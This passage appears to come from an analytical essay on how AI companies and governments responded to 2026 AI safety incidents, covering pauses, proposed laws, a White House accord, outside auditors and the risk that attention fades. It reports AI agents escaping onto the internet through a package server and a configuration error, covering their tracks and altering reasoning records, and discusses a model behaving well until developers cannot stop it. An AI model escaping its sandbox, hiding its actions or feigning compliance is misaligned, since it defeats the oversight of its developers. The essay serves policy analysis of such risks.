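Amodei went further in a second essay on 30 November, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes. Anthropic had postponed its next flagship model's pretraining by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said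 safety incidents had not caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

He also asked Congress for laws that would require:

- risk assessments before training and internal use as well as before release
- testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with a power to block dangerous models
- independent assessors inside companies, with the same access as employees
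- limits on AI that builds its own successors without human involvement
- a slower pace for the most powerful models.

One of his proposals would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new, significantly more powerful model to improve later ones. If a new generation arrives every six months, a 90-day wait leaves each model about three months to help build the next. If one arrives every three months, the wait leaves no time. The rule becomes stricter as development speeds up, which is when people have the least time to notice problems. Anthropic is imposing a milder version on itself, keeping each new model out of capabilities research for 14 days.

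Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would mainly hurt its competitors. A company that has already paid for isolated computing clusters and large safety teams would find such rules easier to follow than a start-up would. But the rules Amodei proposes would also delay Anthropic, and someone who sincerely feared a catastrophe would probably ask for similar ones. The proposals are better judged by their effects than by his motives.

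Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied with their own proposal, which would limit how far AI may surpass people and let developers raise that limit as safety methods improve. They left open who would enforce the limit.

### The White House accord

Between Amodei's two essays, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump on 29 September. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure problems get fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

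OpenAI already had a safety advisory group and a board committee, so its main addition was the auditor. In November, it signed agreements with the outside organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said this work supported its commitments under the accord. The assessors can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including unreleased models and monitoring systems.

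Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, a much deeper assessment than the brief investigation after the July attack. Among other things, they will examine whether the company would detect a model secretly working against its developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

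### Has the attention lasted?

By early December 2026, OpenAI had both launched models and held them back:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 18 August | Announced the two-week pause and the hold on its largest planned run |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | Began an 11-day halt to training and evaluation of its most capable models after another escape |
| Late September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
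| 1 October | Resumed training without internet access |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

In the September escape, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted much more of its work than it had after the July attack, even though the September incident was smaller. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, for reasons that included how well the model stayed within the limits of its task, and told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). These decisions are good evidence that concern about the July attack was still affecting what the company did two months later.

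On 18 November, the day after it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI published a statement on managing risk from training to deployment. It described a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also said it was keeping a process for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to continue. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, had described full safety cases as something the company was still building towards. The statement shows that safety work continued alongside launches, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a finished model failed its safety case.

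Research on flood insurance suggests that attention to a risk may fade after an incident. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher studied insurance take-up in American communities. It rose by about 9 per cent in the year after a large flood, then declined steadily to its earlier level within about nine years. In communities that had not flooded but were in the same television market, take-up rose about a third as much. One flood hardly changes the chance of another, so people who knew their area's full flood history would barely have reacted. Gallagher concluded that the pattern best fits people who learn from recent floods but forget older ones or never knew about them.

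AI companies have not yet had a long period without incidents. Since July there have been new disclosures, another escape and, in November, a lawsuit in which California accused OpenAI of putting growth before safety, and each has brought attention back to the subject. Attention has lasted four and a half months so far, but this does not show that it would last through a year without such events. Anthropic's delay is a slightly better sign because Amodei said no incident had caused it, but the company still decided on it while incidents were in the news.

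Households also drop flood insurance because a policy lasts only a year and they have to decide to pay again. A family that has raised its house above the flood line stays protected after it stops thinking about floods. OpenAI's decision to train without live internet access is more like raising the house, since it stays in place until somebody reverses it. The extra monitoring is more like insurance because the company pays for it on every run. Safety staffing can also shrink gradually, as managers move people back to other work one at a time. If attention at OpenAI fades, the first signs will probably be less monitoring and fewer people working on safety.

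### Preparing for the last incident

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the US government moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security and devoted much of its preparedness effort to terrorism. In 2005, the agency struggled to respond to Hurricane Katrina. The government had good reason to worry about terrorism, but preparing for it did little to prepare New Orleans for a flood.

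AI companies could make the same mistake. The publicised escapes of 2026 mostly involved agents getting onto the internet or breaking into computers, and many of the new safeguards are meant to prevent that. Isolated networks would not stop a customer from using a released model to design a pathogen. OpenAI's changes to training are also sensible but closely matched to what happened in July. It is training models to stop when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, and to stay within their permissions on long jobs.

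OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different, and says its priority is to find methods that work against unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour. The September escape was an early test of this. The agents had reached the internet through a package server in July, and the research model found another way out in September. OpenAI then removed live internet access from its frontier training environments, which protects against more routes than fixing each flaw would. After each incident, a company can look for similarly broad responses by asking what else the AI could have done with the same ability and access.

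### Waiting for a warning

The response to what happened in July could also encourage a dangerous policy of waiting for a warning incident before slowing down. This policy works only if somebody notices a mild incident before a catastrophic one happens.

Suppose that one in ten serious incidents is catastrophic and the rest are mild. If *r* is the catastrophic share and *d* is the share of mild incidents that anyone notices, the chance of getting a recognised warning before the first catastrophe is:

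(1−*r*)*d* / [(1−*r*)*d* + *r*]

If people notice every mild incident, the chance of a warning before the catastrophe is 90 per cent. It is still 82 per cent if they notice half, but it falls to 47 per cent if they notice only one in ten, so the catastrophe is then more likely to come first. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its incidents, and Google's became public four months after they happened. A company that relies on warnings therefore has to spend heavily on looking for them.

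Detection could also get worse as models improve. The agents in July were conspicuous, and their heavy activity knocked out a server. Sam Manning, Chan's colleague at GovAI, said that they had also tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. A more capable model might succeed, and then people would discover only the incidents involving clumsier models.

Some harms may not have a mild form. A hacking agent can do limited damage, and a would-be poisoner may fail, but an infectious pathogen could spread around the world after a single release. A model working against its developers would have reason to behave well until they could no longer stop it. For harms like these, a contrived demonstration may be the best evidence a company will get in time. Executives may have to make a costly decision without seeing a real case, so researchers have good reason to correct the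 faults that Summerfield and colleagues found.
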